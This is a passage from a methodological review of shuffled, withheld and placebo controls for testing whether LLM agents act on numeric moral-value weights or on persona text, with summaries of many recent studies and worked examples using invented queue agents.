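*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter, using data on people instead of agents. About 1,400 participants rated the importance of seven attributes of AI responses, including factuality, safety and creativity, and then rated responses from 21 models. The researchers examined whether people who cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to responses that had it.

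The researchers first measured each attribute with a simple feature of the text. For factuality, this was the density of numbers and capitalised words. Participants whose priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher gave its text feature, on average, only 0.09 points more weight on a 100-point rating scale. The researchers then shuffled the priorities among participants 1,000 times. The average difference in weight with the real priorities was not significantly larger than with the shuffled ones (p = 0.17).

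People's stated priorities seem to reveal more about what they reward than the text features suggested. When the researchers replaced those features with other participants' opinions of how well each model performed on each attribute, the average rose from 0.09 to 0.93. They tested this result by shuffling the attributes instead of the people. They paired each person's priority for factuality with the models' scores on a different attribute, such as safety, and did the same for the other six priorities. Over six such mismatches, the average was −0.06 and the highest was 0.28.

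The mismatches rule out the explanation that people with certain priorities simply preferred good models. Models that participants considered strong on one attribute tended to be strong on all of them, so if that explanation were right, the wrong attributes should have worked nearly as well as the right ones. Both results came from the same people and the same stated priorities, so the weak first result was probably due at least partly to the text features. A study of agents could go wrong in the same way if it measured care by counting kind words in a reply instead of by what the agent did.

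Mismatched pairs can also test whether a persona is consistent. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, had models play personas based on well-known people, fictional characters and ordinary users' chats. Each persona completed a personality questionnaire, chose what to do in 30 everyday situations and answered 18 open questions. Each persona's behaviour matched its own questionnaire better than it matched any other persona's. If the model had answered everything in one general style, all the questionnaires should have matched equally well.

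They also compared mismatched traits. In 63–75% of tests, depending on the dataset, results for the same trait, such as assertiveness, agreed more closely across the three formats than results for different traits did. Both comparisons suggest that the personas affected particular kinds of behaviour. But the same model produced the questionnaire answers and the choices, and the researchers acknowledge that a shared style could still explain part of the agreement. Their personas were entirely in words, apart from one version that stated the traits explicitly, so the comparisons don't show whether numbers would have the same effect.

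### Shuffles that leave some of the profile intact

A random shuffle usually leaves part of a profile unchanged. Each of n labels has a 1/n chance of getting its own weight back, so on average one label keeps its weight, regardless of the number of labels. Five labels, such as the five moral foundations, have 120 possible arrangements.

| Labels that keep their own weight | Arrangements |
|---|---|
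| None | 44 |
| One | 45 |
| Two | 20 |
| Three | 10 |
| All five | 1 |

With only Care and Authority, half of all random shuffles leave each weight on its original value. If a researcher randomly shuffled the two invented agents' weights many times, the average gap would be 45 points, halfway between 55 and 35. The earlier formula would then put the weights' effect at 5 points instead of 10.

When shuffled prompts serve as an experimental condition, the researcher can avoid chance matches by using only arrangements that move every label. One way is to shift the whole list of weights by one place, then two, and so on. Chen and colleagues used mismatches of this kind. With seven attributes, the six shifts pair each weight once with every wrong attribute. A permutation test, however, should keep the arrangements that leave some labels in place. It compares the real pairing with random pairings,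 which sometimes include correct matches. Excluding those matches would make the shuffled results look worse than chance and could make the p-value too small.

Shuffling can't always break every link. Del Giudice and colleagues also tested groups of nine agents, split into families of four, three and two. They gave every agent a false tag but kept the number of each tag the same, so the largest family's four tags had to go to the five agents outside it. Only one of those five could get a different tag, so the members of one smaller family always shared a tag and stayed grouped together. The clusters in these groups still partly matched the real models, scoring 0.18 in Leader Election and 0.29 in Exclusion, which the researchers attribute to the forced overlap.

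A shuffled profile may be much like the original even if every weight moves to a different label. In the liberal profile that Sagar used, swapping the weights for Care and Authority changes each by less than 0.09. Different labels may also imply similar behaviour. Moving a high weight from Benevolence to Universalism probably wouldn't make the queue agent less willing to help an injured stranger, because both values favour helping. Moving it to Conformity would be a better test.

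*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of similar destinations. In the study, groups of six agents answered questions. Two agents in each group received passages with relevant evidence, and the other four received irrelevant passages. Before revising an answer, an agent could see one group member's answer. A program chose that member using records of how useful each one had been to the agent before, including a record for consulting the agent's own previous answer.

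After 40 questions, the researchers gave the groups 40 more, starting with empty, correct or shuffled records. Shuffling left each agent's record of itself in place and moved each of its other five records to a different agent. The 12 groups had 144 records about agents with evidence. After shuffling, 47 of these (32.6%) still referred to an agent with evidence, 24 because they were agents' records of themselves and 23 because they had moved from one agent with evidence to the other.

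Chu's team describes this as a partial disruption, but two of the six agents had evidence, so dealing out the records entirely at random would also have left about a third of them with such agents. The shuffled memory was therefore roughly uninformative about who had evidence, but not consistently wrong. It is a fair test of whether correct records are better than random ones, but a weak test of what happens when an agent's memory points to the wrong colleagues.

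The results fit this reading for one of the two models. The researchers estimated how much reward the program missed by not choosing the most useful group member. On Qwen3-32B, correct records reduced this loss by 7.4% relative to shuffled ones (95% interval 2.5–12.3%), while shuffled records did about as well as empty ones. On Gemma-4-31B-it, the reduction was 4.7%, but the interval included zero. Neither model's final answers were detectably more accurate with correct records than with shuffled ones.

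Chu and colleagues propose a stricter test that would erase agents' records of themselves and move every record about an agent with evidence to one without it. The equivalent for value profiles is to decide in advance which values favour each action, then move the high weights from the values that favour one action to those that favour the other. In the queue decision, the high weights would move from values that favour helping to values that favour keeping the rule.

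### When the shuffled profile makes little sense

A shuffle can create a profile that few people have. For example, a person could easily have high weights on Benevolence and Universalism, which are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, but a shuffle might move one of those weights to Power, opposite Universalism. The agent might then behave less consistently or rely more on its default behaviour simply because the combination is unusual. It is unclear whether numbers alone have this effect, but Lakerveld's textual personas with conflicting parts showed a larger distance between values and actions than coherent personas did.

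Keeping the persona text fixed creates another problem, because the shuffled weights can contradict it. An agent that ignores its whole profile when the weights and text disagree might break the queue rule about 50% of the time in both mixed prompts, so the gap would be close to 0. An agent influenced equally by the weights and text would have almost the same rate, 52.5% in each mixed prompt. For both agents, the formula would give an effect of about 27.5 points for each cue, although the first agent used neither cue in the mixed prompts.

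Agents don't necessarily notice a false statement in their prompt. When Del Giudice and colleagues gave models a false family name and asked which family they belonged to, the models repeated the false name in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%. Shuffling the tags still changed how agents talked. In groups of 12 playing Exclusion, for example, uses of "team" rose from 310 with true tags to 440 with shuffled ones, while uses of "ensure" fell from 873 to 624. A conflict between weights and persona text may be easier to notice than a false model name, because the prompt contains both the weights and the text.

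Swapping complete lists of weights between realistic profiles, while leaving the texts in place, keeps each set of numbers plausible, but the numbers can still contradict the text. Rewriting the text to match the new weights removes the contradiction but makes it impossible to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text.

A researcher can also compare shuffled profiles with one another, for instance by using five foundations and text c and comparing the arrangements that give Care the second-highest weight with those that give it the lowest. All of these conflict with "you look after people first" to some degree, and many are unusual. If the agent still broke the rule more often when Care ranked second than when it ranked last, a general reaction to strange or contradictory prompts would be a less likely explanation. But the contradiction is stronger when Care ranks last,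 so this comparison only reduces the problem.

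## What does withholding the profile show?

Withholding a value profile can show whether the profile made a difference. Researchers can run the agent with no profile, delete only the profile's numbers, or replace the profile with irrelevant text of the same length. They can also leave the agent's prompt unchanged and hide the profile from whoever judges the agent's behaviour. All of these are profile-blind controls, but each tests something different.

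| Control | What changes | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | The agent loses the weights, the persona text and usually the instruction to follow them | Whether all of that together affects behaviour |
| Text without numbers | The agent keeps its persona text but loses the weights | Whether the weights add anything to that text |
| Placebo profile | Irrelevant text replaces the profile | Whether the profile's content matters, beyond its length and form |
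| Blind judge | The judge sees the agent's behaviour but not its profile | Whether the profile left recognisable traces |

Only deleting the numbers treats the weights and the text differently, and the result is hard to interpret when the text gives the same information as the numbers.

### An agent without a profile is not neutral

When no profile is present, a model shows the default behaviour it learned in training. Suppose the invented queue agent breaks the rule in 65% of runs without a profile. The matched prompt Cc, which has the care profile, raises the rate by 15 percentage points to 80%, and Aa, which has the authority profile, lowers it by 40 points to 25%. The model already tended to help the injured person, so the care profile had less behaviour to change. The larger effect of the authority profile therefore doesn't show that the model follows authority profiles more readily.

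Removing a profile also shortens the prompt, and often removes an instruction. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), language models play people seeking help, and the researchers ran seven of these characters with and without their psychological profiles. A program confirmed that the demographic details were byte-identical. The researchers call this a placebo control, but they didn't replace the deleted text, so the prompt shrank from 6,243 characters to 1,723. They also deleted the instruction to enact the profile. The profile contained both trait levels and phrases typical of the character's way of coping, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the levels from that of the phrases.

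### How persistent are the defaults?

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, found that models kept much the same values across many personas. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude 3 and Llama 3. Each model answered two value questionnaires as 200 randomly generated personas, which listed details such as age, religion, income and occupation. On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option.

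To measure this concentration for each moral foundation, Lee and colleagues defined an inertia index:

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

Here H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread over the six options. The index is 0 if all six are equally common and 1 if the model always gives the same answer. The researchers also measured how far the distribution of answers was from the distribution without a persona, where 0 means the two are identical.

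| Foundation | Inertia | Shift from no persona |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.499 | 0.288 |
| Care | 0.460 | 0.285 |
| Loyalty | 0.201 | 0.470 |
| Authority | 0.186 | 0.476 |
| Purity | 0.166 | 0.432 |

Care and Fairness were the hardest to change in all seven models. If the same holds for actions, the queue agent's Care weight may be less likely than its Authority weight to affect what the agent does.

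However, none of these personas gave the model a reason to care less about suffering. A model could perfectly follow a persona who is divorced or works on a farm and still give the same answers about harm. When a detail was relevant to a value, the answers did change. In a subset of three models, the average Tradition score rose from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox ones.

Lee and colleagues also report that the models ranked the values in nearly the same order with and without personas (correlations of 0.90–0.98). Those rankings are averages over many random personas. If some personas raised Authority and others lowered it, the average could stay the same even though every agent responded to its persona. The defaults also depended somewhat on the order of the questions. When the researchers randomised it, Care fell from 0.60 to 0.14 above the average answer, and Fairness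 moved from below the average to slightly above it.

Later work suggests that a direct statement of values can change models' answers when demographic details can't. Yuan and colleagues greatly changed models' political answers with one sentence endorsing or rejecting Care. These were also questionnaire answers, but the result makes it less likely that a Care default is fixed.

### Telling an agent that it has no preference

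A researcher who wants a neutral agent might tell it, for example, that it has no particular leaning between care and authority. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* that such statements often fail to keep behaviour constant.

In one test, Ren and colleagues changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and checked whether the choice between a bright and a muted phone case also changed. The prompt either omitted colour, stated a colour preference, or stated that the user had no consistent leaning. For the neutral user, the probability of picking each case had to stay the same when the attitude to risk changed, but it did not have to be 50%. They counted a shift of more than 15 percentage points as a failure.

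The test covered 477 decisions on each of five open-weight models. At most 3.6% of the decisions failed with a stated preference, compared with 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, with the neutral statement. The neutral statement rarely changed the direction of the influence. In 1,240 cases, the choice shifted both with the neutral statement and without any mention of colour, and in 1,237 of those it shifted the same way.

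A stated preference gives the model an option to pick, whereas a statement of no preference lets other parts of the prompt influence the choice. In the queue scene, an agent with "no leaning between care and authority" might still respond to a line describing it as a retired soldier or a nurse. Asking the agent whether it is neutral wouldn't show whether its choices are, because the models in Ren and colleagues' experiments could accurately report having no colour preference while their choices shifted. These statements of neutrality were all in words, so it is unknown whether equal weights, such as Care 0.5 and Authority 0.5, would work any better.

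### Placebo profiles

If a real profile changes behaviour and a placebo of the same length and form doesn't, the extra text alone is an unlikely explanation.

*Encoding Values* (Balaji, Nema and colleagues, 2025) used this method on written constitutions, each a list of ten principles. Five expressed moral outlooks: intersectional feminism, ecological justice, Ubuntu, Indigenous sovereignty and universal human rights. The other two were a neutral constitution and a placebo made with random adjectives. All seven were matched in length. Four models answered 100 questions under each constitution, giving 2,800 completions. The questions covered everyday advice, policy, dilemmas and rewriting text.

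The moral constitutions improved the responses' judged quality and their alignment with the constitutions' principles, without increasing toxicity. The placebo prompts didn't produce these improvements, so length and a ten-point format can't explain them. The effects appeared in all four models and were strongest on morally charged tasks.

Balaji and colleagues measured only properties of the text, though: its toxicity, its similarity in meaning to the constitution, its use of marker words, and another model's ratings of its authenticity, helpfulness and safety. A response can resemble the ecological constitution by discussing rivers and future generations while recommending what the model would have recommended without it. The experiment shows that value content changed what models wrote, but not whether an agent with the same constitution would act differently.

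*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) provides evidence about actions. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 5, spent 15 sessions improving a program for one of six tasks, such as packing circles into a square or playing the tile game 2048. At the start of each session, an agent received a short statement of one of the four groups in Schwartz's set of ten values: openness (novelty and independence), conservation (security and tradition), self-enhancement (success and power) or self-transcendence (concern for others). One control group received a single sentence stating that the agent had no values, and a placebo group received off-task text of similar length and structure.

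Each condition had ten independent runs per task. The table compares the final programs' scores with those from the "no values" group. Each figure is the chance that a run in the named condition beats a "no values" run, minus the chance of the reverse, so 0 means each is equally likely to beat the other.

| Compared with "no values" | All six tasks | 2048 only |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | −0.10 |
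| Conservation | −0.27 | −0.46 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | −0.88 |
| Placebo | −0.06 | −0.50 |

Over all the tasks, the placebo made no detectable difference (p = 0.355), while openness clearly helped and conservation hurt. On every task, openness also led to longer and more complex code than the control, and conservation led to shorter code. These effects appeared in the work the agents did, so they can't come from repeating value words in an answer.

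In 2048, however, the placebo runs scored significantly below the "no values" control (p = 0.037). This may be a fluke, because with six tasks there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison reaches p < 0.05 by luck, and scores averaged over all the sessions showed no significant difference for this game. If the effect is real, irrelevant text can reduce performance in 2048 about as much as the conservation statement did. Someone who had compared conservation only with the control could then have mistaken an effect of added text for an effect of the value.

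The openness statement tells the agent to prefer a "bold transformation" to a safe, small adjustment, which nearly names the action under study. The placebo shows that the content of this statement mattered, but it can't show whether the agent applied a general value or followed an instruction about how to edit code.

A reminder's position could also explain its effect, because models may pay more attention to recent text. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated trading agents that had mandates such as preserving capital. Some agents received a reminder of their mandate at every step, immediately after the market data. Others received regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. Safder and colleagues conclude that the reminders worked through their content rather than their position. However, every agent kept its original mandate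 in the system prompt, so this placebo tests only the reminder, not the mandate itself.

Inert text is hard to choose. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models biographical facts to induce historical personas. One control replaced these with facts about matters such as Antarctica's climate, and another used a random mixture of facts about the other historical figures. The mixture still produced some of the measured effect for all 15 personas, although significantly less than the correct facts did. A stamp collector's biography could likewise suggest something about the queue agent's respect for rules.

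None of these placebos replaced a list of numbers. A numeric placebo could give the queue agent "Neatness 0.8, Curiosity 0.2", which keeps the digits and layout but names values with little bearing on the decision. If that changed the rate of rule-breaking, the list itself would be affecting behaviour.

### Removing a whole persona

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran a large comparison of agents with and without personas in a game about fairness. One player proposed how to split 30 points with another. The agent, an uninvolved observer with 10 points, could give up 0 to 9 of them to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero. It also rated its emotions on two numerical scales.

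The researchers ran 1,017 agents on each of four models, GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent had the profile of one human participant, which gave their age, gender and results on measures of sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity, social value orientation, symptoms of depression and autistic traits. The researchers then ran another 1,017 agents per model without profiles. The relationship between emotions and punishment was closer to the human pattern in the agents with profiles.

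This comparison supports the claim that the persona prompt as a whole made the simulation more like people. It doesn't show which part of the prompt caused the improvement, because the agents lost their age, gender and all five measures at once. Social value orientation is the part most like a value weight, but emotional reactivity could just as well have caused it.

Another possible explanation is that personas make the agents vary, as people do. Without personas, agents on the same model differ only by chance and in the order of their rounds. Adding 1,017 different personas might bring the overall pattern closer to the human one even if the agents didn't follow their own profiles accurately. Giving each agent another participant's persona would test this.

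The models' defaults also remained visible in the agents with personas. As a group, people punished more as the split became more unfair. The models punished much more at a split of 16 to 14 than at an equal split, and their rate of punishment then stayed high. The models also responded less to the cost of punishing than people did.

When a profile is removed, the rest of the prompt must stay the same. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, asking the models to rate their emotions made them punish more, even though the question assigned them no values. If a no-profile condition also dropped a question like this, the effects of the two changes could not be separated.

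### Deleting only the numbers

Suppose the queue agent with text c and no weights breaks the rule in 75% of runs. Adding weights C raises the rate to 80%, and adding weights A lowers it to 70%. Deleting the weights from the matched prompt Cc therefore changes the rate by 5 points, half the change from replacing C with A. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs, so an experiment that could detect the replacement might miss the deletion.

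If deleting the numbers really changes nothing, the agent may have been ignoring them, or it may have used them only to rank the two values, which text c also does. Deleting them would also change nothing if either cue were enough on its own, or if the agent helped the injured person in nearly every run anyway.

How much we can learn from deleting the numbers therefore depends on what they add to the text. With weights of 0.55 for Care and 0.45 for Authority, text c overstates a slight preference, so an agent that used the size of the weights should become more willing to break the rule once they are deleted. If an agent's behaviour stayed the same, that would be better evidence against an effect of size than the same result with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

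The repetition is sometimes less obvious than in a persona sentence. If researchers deleted the angle from Saponara and colleagues' prompts, or the moral-foundation scores from the simulated executives given both scores and documents, the prompts would still contain the material used to calculate those numbers. If the result didn't change, the agent might have recovered the same information from that material.

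### Judges that don't see the profile

A judge who knows that an agent is supposed to be caring may interpret ordinary politeness as care. Hiding the profile prevents this, and doing so matters most when the judge has to interpret a conversation or an explanation. A program can record simpler outcomes, such as whether the agent broke the queue rule, without a judge.

A blind judge can also try to guess the profile from the behaviour. Suppose half the agents have Cc and half have Aa, and the judge sees one decision from each. The judge does best by guessing Cc when the agent broke the rule and Aa otherwise. With rule-breaking rates of 80% for Cc and 25% for Aa, this strategy is right 77.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. The judge would do equally well whether the weights or the persona text had caused the difference.

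A judge can guess an agent's profile more easily after reading what the agent wrote, but a correct guess is then weaker evidence that the profile affected the agent's decisions. One agent might write "I put people first, but the queue has to be fair" and keep the rule, while another writes "rules matter" and also keeps it. A judge could tell them apart every time even though they made the same decision.

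In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network whose agents each ran on one of five models and had one of 43 personas. They then trained a classifier to recover the personas from 145,090 posts and comments, using the frequencies of words and short strings of letters. Given a new text, it identified the persona of the agent that wrote it 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance.

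Roytburg and Ippolito take this as a sign that the models faithfully embody their personas. The personas certainly left traces in the text, but each agent's prompt contained a biography and up to five earlier posts from the account its persona was based on. An agent given posts about platform economics can reuse their topics and vocabulary, and the classifier can learn those words, even if the persona didn't govern any of the agent's decisions.

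The underlying model was much easier to identify from the text. A similar classifier correctly identified which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas absent from its training data. Each model kept a recognisable style whichever persona it had, which is further evidence of persistent defaults, at least in writing style.

The study also measured how many comments each agent's posts attracted. In networks with two models, the posting agent's persona explained 8.6% of the variation and its model explained 10.2%. With four models, the figures were 5.6% and 31.7%. But the number of comments depends on what other agents do, so the persona may still have influenced its own agent even though it explained a small share of the variation. A blind test of decisions would need a record without the agent's wording, such as which posts it read, answered or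 ignored.

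## Why do the two controls leave the question open?

Shuffling and withholding leave the question open because agents that use their profiles in different ways can respond identically to both controls. No published study appears to have run both on agents with numeric moral weights, so the argument here uses three invented agents that face the same queue decision.

### Three agents that look alike

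The trade-off agent multiplies what is at stake for each value by that value's weight, then chooses the action with the larger total. The top-label agent takes the value with the highest weight as its character and otherwise ignores the sizes of the weights. Both use the persona text only if the prompt has no numbers. The text-first agent follows the persona text and uses the numbers only if there is no text. With no profile, all three follow the model's default, which in this example is to break the rule.

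Suppose care and authority are equally at stake, and each agent starts with the matched prompt Aa (Care 0.2, Authority 0.8, "you respect rules and rank").

| Prompt | Trade-off agent | Top-label agent | Text-first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A with a | Keeps rule | Keeps rule | Keeps rule |
| Weights shuffled, text kept: C with a | Breaks rule | Breaks rule | Keeps rule |
| Weights shuffled, text rewritten: C with c | Breaks rule | Breaks rule | Breaks rule |
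| No text, original weights: A | Keeps rule | Keeps rule | Keeps rule |
| No text, weights shuffled: C | Breaks rule | Breaks rule | Breaks rule |
| Whole profile withheld | Breaks rule | Breaks rule | Breaks rule |
| Only the numbers withheld: a | Keeps rule | Keeps rule | Keeps rule |

Without persona text, the text-first agent's behaviour depends entirely on the weights, so researchers can detect this kind of agent only by shuffling the weights while keeping the text. If a researcher tested the weights alone, found a large effect and then added a readable persona to the prompt, the agent would stop using the weights.

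The result also depends on the starting prompt. If the agents had started with Cc, withholding the whole profile would not have changed their action, because the care profile and the default lead to the same action.

No row distinguishes the trade-off agent from the top-label agent. Swapping 0.2 and 0.8 changes both the order of the values and the size of each weight, and withholding the numbers removes both. With more than two values, a shuffle can distinguish the agents by chance. Suppose the weights are Care 0.4, Authority 0.3, Fairness 0.3 and Purity 0, and that keeping the queue rule serves authority and fairness while breaking it serves care. The trade-off agent keeps the rule, since 0.6 exceeds 0.4, while the top-label agent breaks it. If the weights of Fairness and Purity are swapped, the trade-off agent also breaks the rule, because only 0.3 now counts against the 0.4 for care, and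 the top-label agent doesn't change. But a shuffle that moves every weight to a new label also changes the top label, so the top-label agent acts on a different value each time. Distinguishing the agents reliably requires changing the sizes of the weights without changing their order.

A good match with human values wouldn't separate them either. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, short verbal prompts that stated only which values to favour beat the full profiles, so an agent given only that information can do well on such a measure.

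### The nearest published experiments

The closest design is from Garzon-Vico and colleagues, who simulated 25 chief executives in four versions. They combined two kinds of background, demographic details or documents, with the presence or absence of numeric moral-foundation scores. Comparing the versions with and without scores tests the effect of withholding the numbers with each kind of background. With demographic details alone, the simulated executives' results for Care had a correlation of only 0.18 with the researchers' measure of the real executives' moral strength, which could easily be chance with 25 people, so there was room for the scores to help. But none of the four versions gave an executive another executive's scores, so the design can't show whether an agent would follow numbers that disagreed with its background.

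Experiments on personalisation have used a wider set of controls, but on profiles without weights. *Less Is Personal* (2026) used profiles made up of records from a user's past activity. It swapped whole profiles between users, and also replaced single records with similar ones from other people. Three annotators who didn't know which system had produced which output then compared 200 samples per task. The replacement test excluded any record without three suitable substitutes, so its results apply only to records that resemble someone else's. These tend to be less distinctive, which probably makes the test harder to pass.

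In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents with personalities described in words chose partners from a list. A judge that didn't see the personality descriptions rated the agents' responses to scenarios. It gave the agent described as highly open 5.83 out of 7 for openness, compared with 4.83 for an agent with a balanced personality. The study also randomised the partners' names and order, which ruled out choices based on either. Value labels are harder to randomise because the agent needs their meaning.

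### A weight needs a word

A list of weights always includes text, because "0.8" means nothing without a value name such as "Care" next to it. Even the barest prompt covered so far, the one from Russo and colleagues, contains 60 value names. Shuffling the weights can show that it matters which name has the high number, but not whether the agent used the number for anything except choosing that name.

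The words probably activate much that the model has already learned about these values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent each moral foundation as a separate direction in their internal state, and that pushing the state along one of them changes the model's moral behaviour. Those interventions did not use prompts, but if a model already has a well-developed representation of care, the label and a high number may be enough to activate it, and the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 may have little effect.

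Many prompts attach words to each number. The profile card in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gives a score out of 5 for each personality trait, followed by a description in brackets. It also lists the person's top three Schwartz values with their scores and a summary in words, and ends with guidance on how to communicate and give advice. Shuffling the scores before a program fills in this card would change the text too.

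Lekkerkerker (2026), in *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, argues that small models handle numerical size poorly and replaces the numbers with words. The prompts describe each of six foundations as HIGH or LOW and add up to ten words from a moral dictionary, such as "duty" and "law" for Authority. Those two words would give the queue agent a strong hint about what the label is supposed to mean.

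Labels can also differ in ways that a shuffle doesn't balance. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found a similar problem when measuring how much agents rely on information that shouldn't count, such as an expired credit. Shuffling the labels "valid" and "invalid" among all pieces of information didn't rule out an effect of content, because the invalid pieces might more often contain email addresses, tool names or direct instructions. A stricter test therefore shuffled labels only among pieces with similar content. The share for invalid information was 0.341 with the original labels and 0.301 after the stricter shuffle. Value labels may need similar treatment, because "Care" is an everyday word that suggests an action, unlike "Purity".

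### When numbers become a persona

A model given "Care 0.8, Authority 0.2" might infer what sort of person would have those weights, perhaps a nurse or a kind neighbour, and then act like that person. If it does, "numbers or persona" is a false choice, because the numbers change behaviour through an implied persona, one that the researcher never wrote.

This still counts as an effect of the numbers, but the agent might not weigh anything. The top-label agent is crude because it has only one character per label. A more flexible agent could infer a devoted carer from a weight of 0.9 and a mildly considerate person from 0.6, and its behaviour would then change smoothly with the weight.

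Words alone can produce behaviour that varies by degree. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight personas, ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking, with 50 agents each. Every agent made 120 choices in a foraging game, learning from experience how likely an attack was in each place. None of the personas mentioned the game. The researchers estimated each agent's attitude to risk from its choices, and the estimates closely followed the order of the personas (rank correlation 0.94). So even if an agent's behaviour changes in step with its Care weight, the model may have turned each number into a slightly different persona.

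Researchers can also translate the numbers into prose themselves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines 24 agents by weights on material payoffs, inequality and the environment. In the profiles that value material payoffs, a further setting determines how much other people's payoffs count. The researchers then described each profile's priorities in prose and gave the agents only that description. A model that converts numeric weights into a persona would be doing the same translation internally.

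A persona implied by numeric weights might affect choices unrelated to the weighted values. A Care weight should matter only when someone's welfare is at stake, but a kind neighbour also has a tone of voice and perhaps tastes that have nothing to do with welfare. Ren and colleagues found such effects with verbal personas, whose attitude to risk influenced which phone case they chose. They also gave each agent a decision about risk in regional sales, because an unchanged choice of phone case could simply mean that the agent had ignored the description. The same two tests would suit numeric weights, but neither a shuffle nor a profile-blind control includes an unrelated choice. Even if the weights did change unrelated choices, that wouldn't prove that the model had inferred a persona, since the word "Care" might affect tone directly.

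### Every control creates a new prompt

The row that identifies the text-first agent uses a mixed prompt, in which the weights and the persona text contradict each other. Suppose a fourth invented agent decides by its weights, checks the result against the text, and follows the text only if the two disagree. It would behave like the text-first agent in every row of the table. But in matched prompts, which are the ones people use, it decides by its weights. A researcher who concluded from the mixed prompt that this agent ignores its weights would be wrong about most of its behaviour.

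*PsyAgent* (2026) tested whether its personality profiles did more than lengthen the prompt by replacing their content with material from a mismatched profile of the same format and length. A shorter prompt could not explain the whole effect of removing a profile. But the paper notes that the mismatched material may introduce contradictory cues, so this control does not isolate the effect of losing the profile's meaning.

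Withholding information avoids the contradiction, but the model may guess what is missing. For this reason, Saponara and colleagues used two kinds of prompt. One told the model only that it was a participant in a behavioural experiment, and the other revealed the experiment's aim and asked the model to predict what a participant would do. They note that hiding an experiment's purpose, which is good practice with people, may lead a model to infer the missing context differently in each condition. Likewise, a queue agent without a profile might assume that it is a hospital receptionist, while one with a profile would not need to guess.

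Morally irrelevant text changes some models' moral choices. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding neutral text to clear-cut moral scenarios reduced Llama-3.2-3B's rate of moral choices from 96.2% to 75.7%. Gemma-3-4B's rate hardly changed (97.6% and 97.9%). The effects were about as large when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant context. If removing a profile changes the behaviour of a model like Llama-3.2-3B, the profile's values may have contributed little to that change.

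### When nothing changes

A control may leave behaviour unchanged even if the numbers matter, because something else in the prompt may already have pushed the rate as high as it can go. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports an example of this ceiling effect. Agents could give a website real or false information about themselves, with or without a link to its privacy policy. Agents whose persona stressed security and privacy gave false information in 99 or 100 of 100 runs whether or not the link was there. Agents whose persona referred to the scenario did so in 100 runs without the link and 21 with it. The first persona had hidden a large effect of the link, and a strongly worded text c could hide an effect of the weights in the same way.

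Even without a persona, models can favour one option so strongly that a value weight has little room to show an effect. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models whether they would report someone's wrongdoing and whether people would. The models' own decisions favoured reporting more than 90% of the time on average, but they predicted that people would report in only around 50% of cases. A Loyalty weight would have much more room to show an effect on the predictions, although predicting what someone will do is a different task from deciding what to do.

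The strongest evidence that a model's defaults can keep its actions from changing comes from a set of numeric profiles. In *Virtue Profiles and Value-Aligned Actions in Language Model Decision-Making*, Schnell (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B scores from 1 to 5 for courage, temperance, justice and wisdom. The 40 profiles differed only in their scores, and the prompt defined the four virtues in the same words each time. The model rated its agreement with a value in a given setting, and in a separate run chose among six actions, three supporting the value and three opposing it. With low scores, it disagreed with the value but chose a supporting action in 61.7% of cases.

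The published rates imply an even sharper contrast. The model agreed with the value in about 82% of scenarios with no profile and about 11% with low scores, yet it chose a supporting action in about 70–71% of scenarios in both conditions. The action rate was also about the same for balanced and uneven profiles. Schnell concludes that training determines the direction of the choice and the profile only adjusts its intensity. The stable actions may be partly reasonable, since it isn't obvious that an agent with little courage or wisdom should oppose values such as honesty. The model did not simply ignore the scores, though, because its stated agreement changed.

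Redundancy can also produce a null result, as the earlier example with two sufficient cues showed. *PersonaForge* (2026) removed parts of 40 simulated users' prompts. Deleting personality traits, human flaws or behaviour settings made little difference on most measures, and the researchers call these parts a "redundant ensemble". Deleting the users' connected memories, which the other parts apparently couldn't replace, significantly affected four measures.

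There may also be too few runs to detect a difference. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island. The researchers reran five of them without their persona file and with a shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. With five runs per condition, even the 55-point gap between the invented queue agents would have a standard error of about 26 points, so a moderate effect would not be detectable.

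### One model, one task, one wording

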